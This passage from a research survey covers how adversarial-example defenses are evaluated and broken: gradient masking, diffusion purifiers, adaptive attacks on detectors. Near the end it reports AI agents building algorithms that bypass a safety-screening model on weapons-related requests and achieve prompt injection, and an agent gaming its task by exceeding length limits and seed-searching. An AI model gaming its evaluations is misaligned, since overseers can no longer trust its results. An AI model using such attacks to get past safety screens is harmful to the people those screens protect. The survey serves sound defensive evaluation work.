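An attack that averages the gradient over too few draws will often get its sign wrong. Suppose a pixel's slope averages +1 but varies between draws along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, an average over 20 draws about 19%, and an average over 100 about 2%. An evaluator who uses one draw per step can therefore make a random defense look strong only because the search was poor.

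Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking the model with its random choices fixed at one value. If the attack fails even then, the fault is probably in the attack. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. They also warn against trusting a very large number of random combinations, since an adversarial example that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest. For example, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a random-resizing defense to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

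### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense may run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. An attacker differentiates the whole loop by multiplying the derivatives of all the repetitions. Over 100 repetitions, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time ends at about 0.00003 of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth each time ends nearly 14,000 times larger. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it can tolerate a small gradient, but not one in which rounding errors outweigh the true values.

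The remedy is reparameterization. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then writes the image as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$ instead of $x$, computing gradients through $f(h(z))$ without having to differentiate the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits. Its developers trained a generator $G$ to turn random vectors $z$ into realistic digits. Faced with a new image, the defense searches for the generated digit closest to it and classifies that digit instead. Here $G$ itself can serve as $h$, and the attacker minimizes

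$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the generated digit close to the original image, $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets it wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The search succeeded on every image, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier needed. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would thus offer little protection.

However, the actual Defense-GAN searches only approximately and often moves such an image to a slightly different one that is no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues' reparameterized attack therefore failed against the real implementation, and a BPDA attack reduced accuracy only to 55%. Defense-GAN's limited protection came from an imperfection in the search that its developers had not intended as a defense.

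### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues developed these methods while studying the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They examined all nine whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, although one of these, the nearest-neighbor detector, was not intended as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks fully circumvented six of these and partially circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN.

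| Defense | Obstacle to the gradient | Test images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbor detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Random pruning of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
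| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

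The $\ell_2$ budgets are averages per pixel. For defenses that developers had proposed combining with adversarial training, the table gives the accuracy of the defense alone. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image toward more probable ones, had a published accuracy of 46%. Its developers had dismissed an attack on the full system because of the vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

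The two defenses that proved as robust as claimed both train the network on adversarial examples and have no component that blocks the gradient. Attacks on them still succeed on many images, but no more often than the developers had reported. Mądry and colleagues had already run every test for masking that Athalye and colleagues would later recommend. The developers of cascade adversarial training, which reuses adversarial examples from one model to train another, had applied a strong iterative attack and reported only 16% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% at the same budget. The claim for cascade training held because its developers had measured its weakness correctly. Several of the broken defenses had been published with much better results.

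### Purifying images with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used generative models to pull an image back toward natural ones. Developers returned to the idea with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the incoming image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

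$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon,$$

and then has a diffusion model clean up the result before an ordinary classifier sees it. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the image survives. With too little noise, the attacker's changes remain, and with too much, the content of the picture disappears.

The cleaning can take hundreds of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) points out that the resulting computation is thousands of layers deep, so an attacker's gradients may vanish or explode, and that the added noise makes them unstable. The ordinary way of computing a gradient also stores every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

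Many evaluators turned to BPDA because it needs no gradient from the purifier. But its simplest form assumes that the purifier barely changes its input, $g(x) \approx x$. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, whereas diffusion purifiers make large structured changes. Training a network to stand in for the purifier may not help either. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used such a network left accuracy at 69%. An attack with the full gradient on a shorter, nine-step purifier reduced accuracy to about 28%, measured on the images that the system had originally classified correctly. The two purifiers differed, so the gradient does not explain the whole gap.

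The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward, without storing the steps in between. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested how much this mattered, using a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and is short enough to differentiate directly. Lee and Kim used the surrogate's gradients to attack the real defense on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. For GDMP, a purifier that uses the original image to guide the cleaning, accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with the surrogate.

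Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defense that doesn't use a diffusion model. Its developers had also used the adjoint method. The underlying classifier had 53.69% accuracy. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76%, but an attack with the full gradient reduced it to 49.28%, so the defended system was less robust than the classifier alone.

They recommended differentiating through the full defense where memory allows and using the surrogate otherwise. They also preferred PGD with averaging to AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows this advice for the same reason, though its comparison with adversarial training uses AutoAttack with full gradients.

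### Exact gradients and the bugs that spoiled them

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximating. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image after each step. Going backward, the attacker recomputes one step at a time, finds its derivative and discards the rest. If $x'_t$ is the image with $t$ cleaning steps left, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\,\frac{\partial x'_t}{\partial x'_{t+1}}.$$

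Only the memory for the saved images still grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that the attack took about twice as long as the ordinary method, which ran out of memory after 150 steps.

Du and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure had 86.08% accuracy under BPDA and 41.76% under PGD with exact gradients. Accuracy fell by a larger proportion for a purifier that takes 1,500 steps guided by an energy-based model, a network that gives natural images low "energy". Its published accuracy under BPDA was 54.9%. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function so that they could differentiate through it, and measured 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

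Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the program is correct. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reported problems in all the earlier implementations it examined. Rounding could make the time steps in the backward pass differ from those in the forward pass. Some programs did not use the same random noise in both passes, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on that noise. Others averaged the gradient over too few random draws. With these problems fixed, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, whereas an earlier full-gradient evaluation had used more steps and lowered it only to 62.11%.

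The most extreme case Kassis and colleagues found was MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to take a derivative of a derivative, which common software does only if the user turns it on. The developers had therefore attacked their defense without any meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even with the defense purifying each image 128 times and taking a majority vote.

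### Scoring a defense that gives random answers

A random purifier may classify the same image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose it gets an attacked image wrong on two attempts out of ten. An evaluator who tests the image once will usually count it as robust. The attack succeeds under a worst-of-ten rule but fails under a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues' results for DiffPure show how much the choice of rule matters. The table lists them with the other re-evaluations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which used different samples of images and in some cases different classifiers.

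| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | One purification | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | Average of 50 | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
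| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Worst of 10 | 17.19% |

Most of the drop from DiffPure's early robust accuracy figures came when evaluators stopped using the adjoint method and BPDA. Lee and Kim had already found this drop in 2023 with a surrogate that took little compute, and exact gradients have since changed the result much less than the scoring rule has. DiffPure's robust accuracy is about 40%, somewhat below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' classifier in 2018.

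Scoring errors can also favor the attacker. Kang and colleagues reported that their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and purified each final image 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that an evaluation overstates an attack's strength if it counts an image as broken the first time a random purification fails. Scoring with a single purification is also noisy. On the same 60 images, three trials of Du and colleagues' own attack gave accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification per image, while results with 50 purifications ranged from 55% to 58%.

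Researchers disagree about whether averaging gradients suits these defenses. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that an average over all purifications mixes conflicting directions, so they concentrate their attack on the purifications that are easiest to fool. In their tests, this left DiffPure with 22.66% accuracy under worst-of-ten scoring, compared with 36.91% under a standard full-gradient attack. Kassis and colleagues then ran both attacks with corrected gradients. Under majority voting, DiffHammer beat the standard attack by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and it did clearly worse on GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the standard attack. Much of its original advantage therefore seems to have come from faulty gradients in the attack it was compared with.

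The remaining robustness may come more from randomness than from purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that the purifiers evade the attack through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. A defender can legitimately keep fresh random draws secret, so this does not invalidate a claim about a single submission. But someone who sends spam or phishing pages can resubmit the same thing until it gets through, and for that attacker the worst-of-ten figure is more relevant. Majority voting reduces the risk but requires running the purifier many times. Kassis and colleagues also defeated majority voting, using smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels to reduce accuracy to at most 3.13%. They limited these changes by a measure of visible difference instead of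 an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so their result does not refute a claim about $\ell_\infty$ robustness.

Evaluation practice in 2026 is still uneven. *ADBM* (2024) criticized evaluations of DiffPure for using the surrogate in place of the full gradient, or for computing the full gradient with too few steps or random draws. *NADD* (2026) still describes the surrogate as the most precise approximation available and tests a new purifier with it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers purifiers for the web pages that software agents view, differentiates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA for JPEG compression, which the identity function approximates reasonably well. When it ran a longer attack on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the shorter attack had overestimated robustness even with an exact gradient.

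## Designing an attack for the particular defense

An attacker can use a useful gradient to decide how to change an input, but still has to choose an objective. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they tailor the attack to the details of one defense and try to refute its claims. After building a defense, developers should ask what attack could possibly defeat it, and then show that every plausible candidate fails. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers chose those settings for older defenses.

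By 2020, most developers had accepted that a defense should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defense, but their evaluations still missed successful attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defenses, most of which had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks.

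### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack targets the whole defense, from the raw input to the final decision. One of the thirteen defenses tested by Tramèr and colleagues compresses an image to its largest frequency components and classifies the reconstruction. Its developers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then ran them through the compression and found that they no longer worked. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who changes up to 55 pixels, although changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

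The attack's loss function also has to match what counts as success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger. An evaluator can check this by imagining an optimizer that always finds the input with the best possible loss. If that input could still fail to fool the defense, the loss function is wrong, and a longer search will not fix it.

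To choose an objective, the attacker needs a hypothesis about why the defense might fail. Another of the thirteen defenses scored each class by adding up four terms from three networks, and also used random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the terms were not equally important, and found that only one varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. On CIFAR-10, the defense took its features from a standard image network, which suggested an even simpler attack. The attackers changed each image until its features matched those of an image from another class, which defeated both the classifier and the detector every time.

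### A classifier with a detector

Many defenses leave the classifier alone and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker then has to make the classifier give a wrong label without setting off the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, started from their own earlier attack on ordinary classifiers, which looks for a small change that produces a target label $t$ by minimizing

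$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The loss $\ell$ falls as the target label's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is larger by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between the attack's success and the size of the change, and the attacker finds it by trial and error.

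The obvious way to include a detector is to add a second loss, $\ell_D$, which is lower when the detector is less suspicious:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \lambda\,\ell_D(x')\big).$$

But a weighted sum of this kind can fail even when successful inputs are easy to find. Suppose the attacker controls a single number $s$, which starts at 0 and can go up to 10. The classifier gives the wrong label when $s$ is above 4, and the detector raises an alarm when $s$ is above 6, so any value between 4 and 6 succeeds. If the attacker maximizes $(s-4) - \lambda(s-6)$, no weight $\lambda$ leads the search to those values, because the slope is $1-\lambda$ everywhere. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the search runs up to 10 and sets off the alarm. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the search stays at 0, where the classifier is right. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the slope is zero and the search has no direction to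 follow.

The fix is to stop rewarding progress on each goal once the attacker has met it. Minimizing $\max(4.5-s,\,0) + \max(s-5.5,\,0)$ moves $s$ up from 0 to 4.5, where both terms are zero and the attack succeeds.

Differences in scale between terms can also stall the search. If one term has a much steeper gradient, it determines the search direction and the other has almost no effect. The balance can also change during the search, so a weight that works at one stage can be useless at another. Probabilities are especially prone to this. In a two-class model, a probability is about 40,000 times more sensitive to a change in the logits when they are tied than when they differ by 12.

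The two losses may also conflict. One detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcription. If an attacker pushes the partial transcription toward whatever the full one currently contains, the target keeps changing. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed both toward a fixed phrase, and fooled the recognizer and the detector every time. The median change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

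Carlini and Wagner avoided a separate detector loss by merging the classifier and detector into one function with an extra label for "adversarial". The merged function $G$ keeps the classifier's logits $Z_F$ as the scores of the ordinary labels. If $Z_D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm, the extra label gets the score

$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{j} Z_F(x)_j.$$

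Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 10. The extra label scores 12 if $Z_D$ is 0.2, so $G$ outputs the extra label, and 8 if $Z_D$ is −0.2, so $G$ outputs the ordinary label. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, any input that makes $G$ output the target label has fooled both parts. The attacker can run the original attack on $G$ as if it were an ordinary classifier. Because $G$ stays on roughly the same scale as the logits, a single value of $c$ can work.

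Another detector rejects an image if its internal features look unlike those of training images with the same label. Carlini and Wagner attacked it in two phases. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, then started a new search from it with an added term that becomes zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. This let them use a different $c$ for each phase.

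An attacker can sometimes succeed without a joint loss. One detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if changing the label takes too many gradient steps. Its developers attacked it with a sum of four losses, only one of which had a weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four. Instead, they made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence and searched along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point was too stable, they moved toward the original image, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved back toward the adversarial example. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

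### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They used three attackers: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Many developers had tested their detectors only against weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. One detector that examined the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples from such attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 81% but also rejected 28% of natural images.

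The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table gives results for several of them. The last column shows the average $\ell_2$ change a successful attack needed without and with the detector.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Change needed by the informed attacker |
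|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The two detectors at the top of the table look almost perfect against an attacker who is unaware of them, but an attacker who knew about them succeeded every time with only a slightly larger change to the input. An attacker who knew about the defense but lacked the trained detector did nearly as well. Carlini and Wagner fooled the extra-label defense 98% of the time using a substitute trained on other data.

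The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off and rejects the image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it through a merged function like $G$, but the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the measure of disagreement, which uses probabilities instead of logits, so that no value of $c$ worked. They then dropped the merged function, fixed the random choices in several copies of the network, and looked for an image that all the copies would mislabel in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The necessary change to the image grew about fivefold on CIFAR-10 but remained invisible. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

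Finding out why a detector works can also show how to beat it. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined used principal component analysis and was good at separating natural MNIST digits from adversarial ones. They found that it was reacting to the borders of the images. The borders are nearly always black in MNIST, and attacks had left faint marks there. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by leaving the borders unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

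The pair had included an unaware attacker, which they called "zero-knowledge", only to show that some detectors failed even under the easiest conditions for the defender. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the pair regretted not making this purpose explicit, and asked researchers to stop citing the study in support of that threat model. They see no justification for studying the threat model, and call defending against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum".

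### Thirteen defenses that had tested adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these evaluations were good enough, they chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Each defense had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they did not pick cases according to the result. Their notes list three of the selected defenses as having no explicit adaptive analysis.

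All thirteen defenses were weaker than claimed. The table shows those with directly comparable figures on CIFAR-10. Perturbation budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defense | Budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that change abruptly |
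| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped too early |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 32% | Did not average over random choices |
| Asymmetrical training, separate classifier | 0.031 | 30% | 11% | Loss did not match success |
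| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | 0.031 | 55% | 37% | Loss did not match success |

Tramèr and colleagues broke these defenses without new techniques. Developers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to this by presenting only the attack that finally worked, so they also described their initial guesses and failed attempts. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

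They drew several recurring lessons:

- Start with gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add complications only if that fails.
- Attack the full defense or something very close to it, including any preprocessing.
- Find the components that matter most and target those.
- Choose an objective that is easy to optimize. Targeting each wrong label in turn often works better than asking for any wrong label.
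- Check that a better loss always means a stronger attack.
- Try different kinds of search, since a gradient attack is not always the best.
- If the defense includes adversarial training, train it against a strong attack.

Like thermometer encoding, ME-Net shows why the strength of the training attack matters. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers combined this with adversarial training, but the training attack did not handle the randomness well. The combined defense was 32% accurate under the new attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%.

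These lessons allow exceptions. One defense takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker only needs to fool two of them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of all three because they wanted to try the simplest loss first, though they knew it did not quite match the goal. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

### Three defenses in detail

Mixup inference blends the incoming image with several randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs, which is meant to dilute the attacker's changes. The developers reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the blending and about 57% against an adaptive one. For a version with adversarial training, the two attacks gave very similar results, which suggested that the adaptive attack was poor. In the code, the adaptive attack ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting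 changes. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack and averaged the gradient over the blends at each step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the blending, so the defense had added almost nothing.

"The Odds are Odd", a detector from 2019, assumes that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than natural images. For the predicted label $y$ and each other label $i$, it computes how far noise $\delta$ shifts the logits from $y$ toward $i$:

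$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

If the sum is too high for any $i$, the detector rejects the image. Suppose that $y$ leads by 8 on a natural image and by 7 after noise, so the sum is −7 + 8 = 1. PGD keeps raising the model's confidence in $y$, so $y$ might lead by 30 before noise and by 15 after it, for a sum of −15 + 30 = 15. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, where $y$ might lead by only 0.1 and noise might put the original label ahead by 6, for a sum of 6 + 0.1 = 6.1. Both attacks therefore produce sums well above the natural image's.

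The developers had also averaged PGD over the noise. This reduced $s_1$ but left the excessive confidence in $s_2$. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a successful adversarial example should have about the same confidence and stability as a natural image. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The attack with the new objective always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attackers also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Its developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the same budget. They had also averaged over the noise in their attack, but had used the wrong objective.

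Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defense, asymmetrical adversarial training, to withstand attack. For each class, its developers used adversarial examples to train a detector to recognize genuine members. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. But if the classifier labels the image "dog", only the dog detector matters, and raising the truck detector's score wastes part of the attack's budget.

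In the other version, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the defense rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack on this version used the highest score for a wrong label as the loss to maximize. Suppose the image shows a cat, and the cat detector scores 3 and the dog detector 2. Raising both scores by 4 improves the loss from 2 to 6, but the label is still "cat", so even a perfect optimizer could fail with this loss.

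Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target label $t$ and worked in stages. For the version with detectors only, where $h_i$ is the score of detector $i$, the attack maximizes

$$L(x',t) = \begin{cases} h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x') & \text{until this lead reaches } \kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

The attack first makes the target detector's score the highest, then raises that score enough to avoid rejection. It runs 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong labels and keeps the best result. With the defense set to reject 5% of natural images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. A similar attack on the version with a separate classifier lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

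### When is an adaptive evaluation finished?

The developers of most of these defenses had tested an adaptive attack. But an attack can be designed for a particular defense and still be weak. A skilled attacker may break a defense that a less skilled one would report as robust. Developers may object that they can never finish testing, since a critic can always propose one more attack. No one can literally follow the instruction to show that every attack that might work fails.

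One reply is that any fixed rule for when to stop testing would be worse. As Tramèr and colleagues also stress, a defense can stop any given attack without being robust. Developers could therefore build a worthless defense that withstands a standard set of attacks, perhaps without realizing that it is worthless.

An attempt to refute a defense, however, can stop once it shows that the defense does not help. Mixup inference had fallen to almost the same accuracy as its underlying classifier, so a further attack could not have changed the conclusion that the blending did not help. It is harder to know when to stop if some robustness remains. For asymmetrical training, Tramèr and colleagues gave reasons to think that 37% was close to the true accuracy under attack. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was simple too, which left less room for mistakes.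 Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point.

If developers publish their code, along with the attacks they tried and why each failed, someone more skilled can continue where they stopped, so the evaluation depends less on any one attacker's skill. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they studied and had to rebuild them. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied.

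These replies are good reasons to keep using adaptive attacks, but the result still depends on who runs them. The thirteen cases suggest that even well-intentioned developers often miss attacks on their own defenses, so a robustness figure deserves more trust when outside experts have tried to break the defense than when it comes from the developer alone.

### Can adaptation be automated?

If software could design adaptive attacks, evaluations would depend less on the evaluator's skill. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that no automated tool could do this comprehensively. AutoAttack, the standard bundle of four attacks, had been tried on four of the thirteen defenses they attacked, and it only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those with detectors. But unlike AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks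 each time, a language model agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well AI agents could design attacks for particular defenses. They searched 612,495 research papers for defenses against adversarial images, narrowed them to 211 diverse ones with public code, and got 46 of them to run. These gave 51 real defenses, because some papers had several defenses or implementations. They added 24 from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defenses to be as easy to analyze as possible. An agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than a standard amount. It breaks the defense if accuracy falls below half its original value.

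General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent that works in four steps. It gets the defense to run on an image, makes the computation differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends this to PGD. Two of Anthropic's models gave contrasting results with it:

| Model | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
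| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The model that did better on the exercises did worse on research code, so exercises are a poor guide to practical ability. The counts behind the 13% are inconsistent, with six of the 51 defenses in one place and nine in another, but the gap between exercises and research code is large with either count.

Many of the failures had little to do with designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run only 31 of the 51 real defenses in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable, got a successful single-step attack on 13, and broke 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The agents also had trouble adapting their attacks to the defenses. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model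 never found the right fix. In one case, it made up a gradient for an operation that had none, using just the sum of the pixel values. Even giving the models a published attack on the same defense did not help much.

A few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses, and their best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. The project's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores all come from pre-2026 models, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

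In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on attacks that people had designed. Researchers gave them more than 30 existing algorithms that use gradients to find a short text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. The agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times. One target was an open model from OpenAI that screens requests for other models. On 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agent had not seen, the best existing algorithm got past the screening 47.5% of the time, and the agent's best algorithm did so 80% of the time. Other algorithms, which agents had developed on unrelated models, had a 100% success rate at prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method reached 82% after automated tuning.

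The agents mostly recombined known methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library of existing algorithms, and 2.12 when it started with only one. It also began to cheat after running out of real improvements, for example by exceeding the permitted text length and searching for lucky random seeds. Cheating lowered the loss on the practice task but did not help on new ones.

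*Claudini* describes this as automating the principle that evaluators should tailor attacks to a defense, but its results only partly support that description. People chose the outputs that the attacks had to force, including one that made the screening model skip its reasoning and approve the request, and the agents then found better ways to force them. The algorithms that defeated Meta-SecAlign were not tailored to that model, so this result shows that agents can build stronger general attacks. It is a different task to work out that a detector uses only one of its scores, or that an attack has become too confident, and *AutoAdvExBench* comes closer to testing that.

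*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least withstand attacks designed by such agents. This is a reasonable minimum because the *AutoAdvExBench* agent cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defense, depending on the model. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) already uses a similar loop, in which a model writes new attacks as code and a fixed program checks whether they succeeded. A defense that survives such a loop would still need to be tested by human attackers. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues noted that human experts still routinely broke language models and defenses that had withstood automated attacks.

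## Whether the attack searched hard enough

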